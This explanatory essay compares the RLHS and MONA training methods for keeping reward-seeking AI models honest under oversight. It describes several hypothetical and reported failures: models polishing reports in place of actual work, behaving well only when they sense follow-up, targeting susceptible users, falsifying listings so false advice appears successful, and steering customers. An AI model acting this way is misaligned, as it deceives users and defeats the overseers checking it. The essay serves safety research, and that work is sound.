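Grading work after its results are known would probably change a reward-seeking model's behavior more than its goal. If a client rates a repair after using the machine for a month, the model's surest way to please the client is to repair the machine properly. But if the client relies on a report the model wrote, the model can improve the report instead of the repair. Late grading therefore helps when the model doesn't control the evidence that reaches the grader.

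Even then, the model may behave well only when there are signs that someone will check. Most users never report back, and a model that could identify those who will might give its best advice only to them. This is plausible because one of the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned to single out susceptible users. Choosing users for follow-up at random, with no sign of it in the conversation, would remove the cue, but it would not show whether the model would stay honest if it had evidence that the follow-ups had ended.

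### Can hindsight and MONA work together?

RLHS shows raters more of the consequences and MONA hides them, but the methods guard against different failures, so they conflict less than they seem to. RLHS stops a chatbot from being rewarded for misleading raters about what will happen. MONA stops a system from learning a sequence of steps that earns reward for reasons the overseer does not understand.

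MONA and RLHS each leave the other's problem unsolved. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, MONA's approval score amounts to an immediate rating, so an overseer who believed a false claim about 8K would reward it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA therefore can't cure sycophancy. Hindsight feedback has hardly been tested on tasks with many steps, because a visit to the RLHS shop ends in a single purchase. In a brief discussion of RLHS, Farquhar and colleagues conclude that, for future superhuman systems, it would be safer to keep using foresight and find other ways to help overseers recognize misleading answers.

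RLHS works only if the assistant's words cannot alter the simulated result of a purchase. Suppose an assistant writes a shop's product listings and later advises its customers. If the simulator uses those listings, a false listing makes false advice appear to turn out well, and training on the combined result rewards both the listing and the advice. A developer could instead use each method where it is strong.

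To prevent this, the developer could have an overseer score the listings against the manufacturer's specifications, without letting the results of Tuesday's advice affect that score. The simulator would use the specifications too. Judging the advice in hindsight would then give the assistant no reason to falsify the listings. But the assistant could not learn from sales that an unusual layout helps customers, unless the overseer saw why it would.

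The second loan experiment shows that this division isn't enough if the outcome measure is incomplete. Training there also optimized only one step ahead, but the model learned to influence whoever made the next decision. In the shop, the customer makes that decision, and the assistant could still steer them toward an overpriced set, as in the dishwasher example.

Overseers, rather than the system, could also learn from outcomes. They would study how earlier advice had turned out, then score new steps only on their forecasts of the results. An overseer who had seen many students drop out of a course would stop approving it for beginners. Overseers' judgment would improve with experience, which would raise the ceiling that Silver and Sutton worry it puts on the system's performance.

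The safeguard depends on how the overseer learns. If a reward model stands in for the overseer and developers refit it every week to the results of the system's own actions, a trick that worked last week will score well this week. The system would then still be learning from outcomes, only more slowly. A person who asks why something worked before approving it again has a chance to catch the trick. Farquhar and colleagues tested neither arrangement. The second would take a lot of work, because someone has to understand each success before the system may learn from it.
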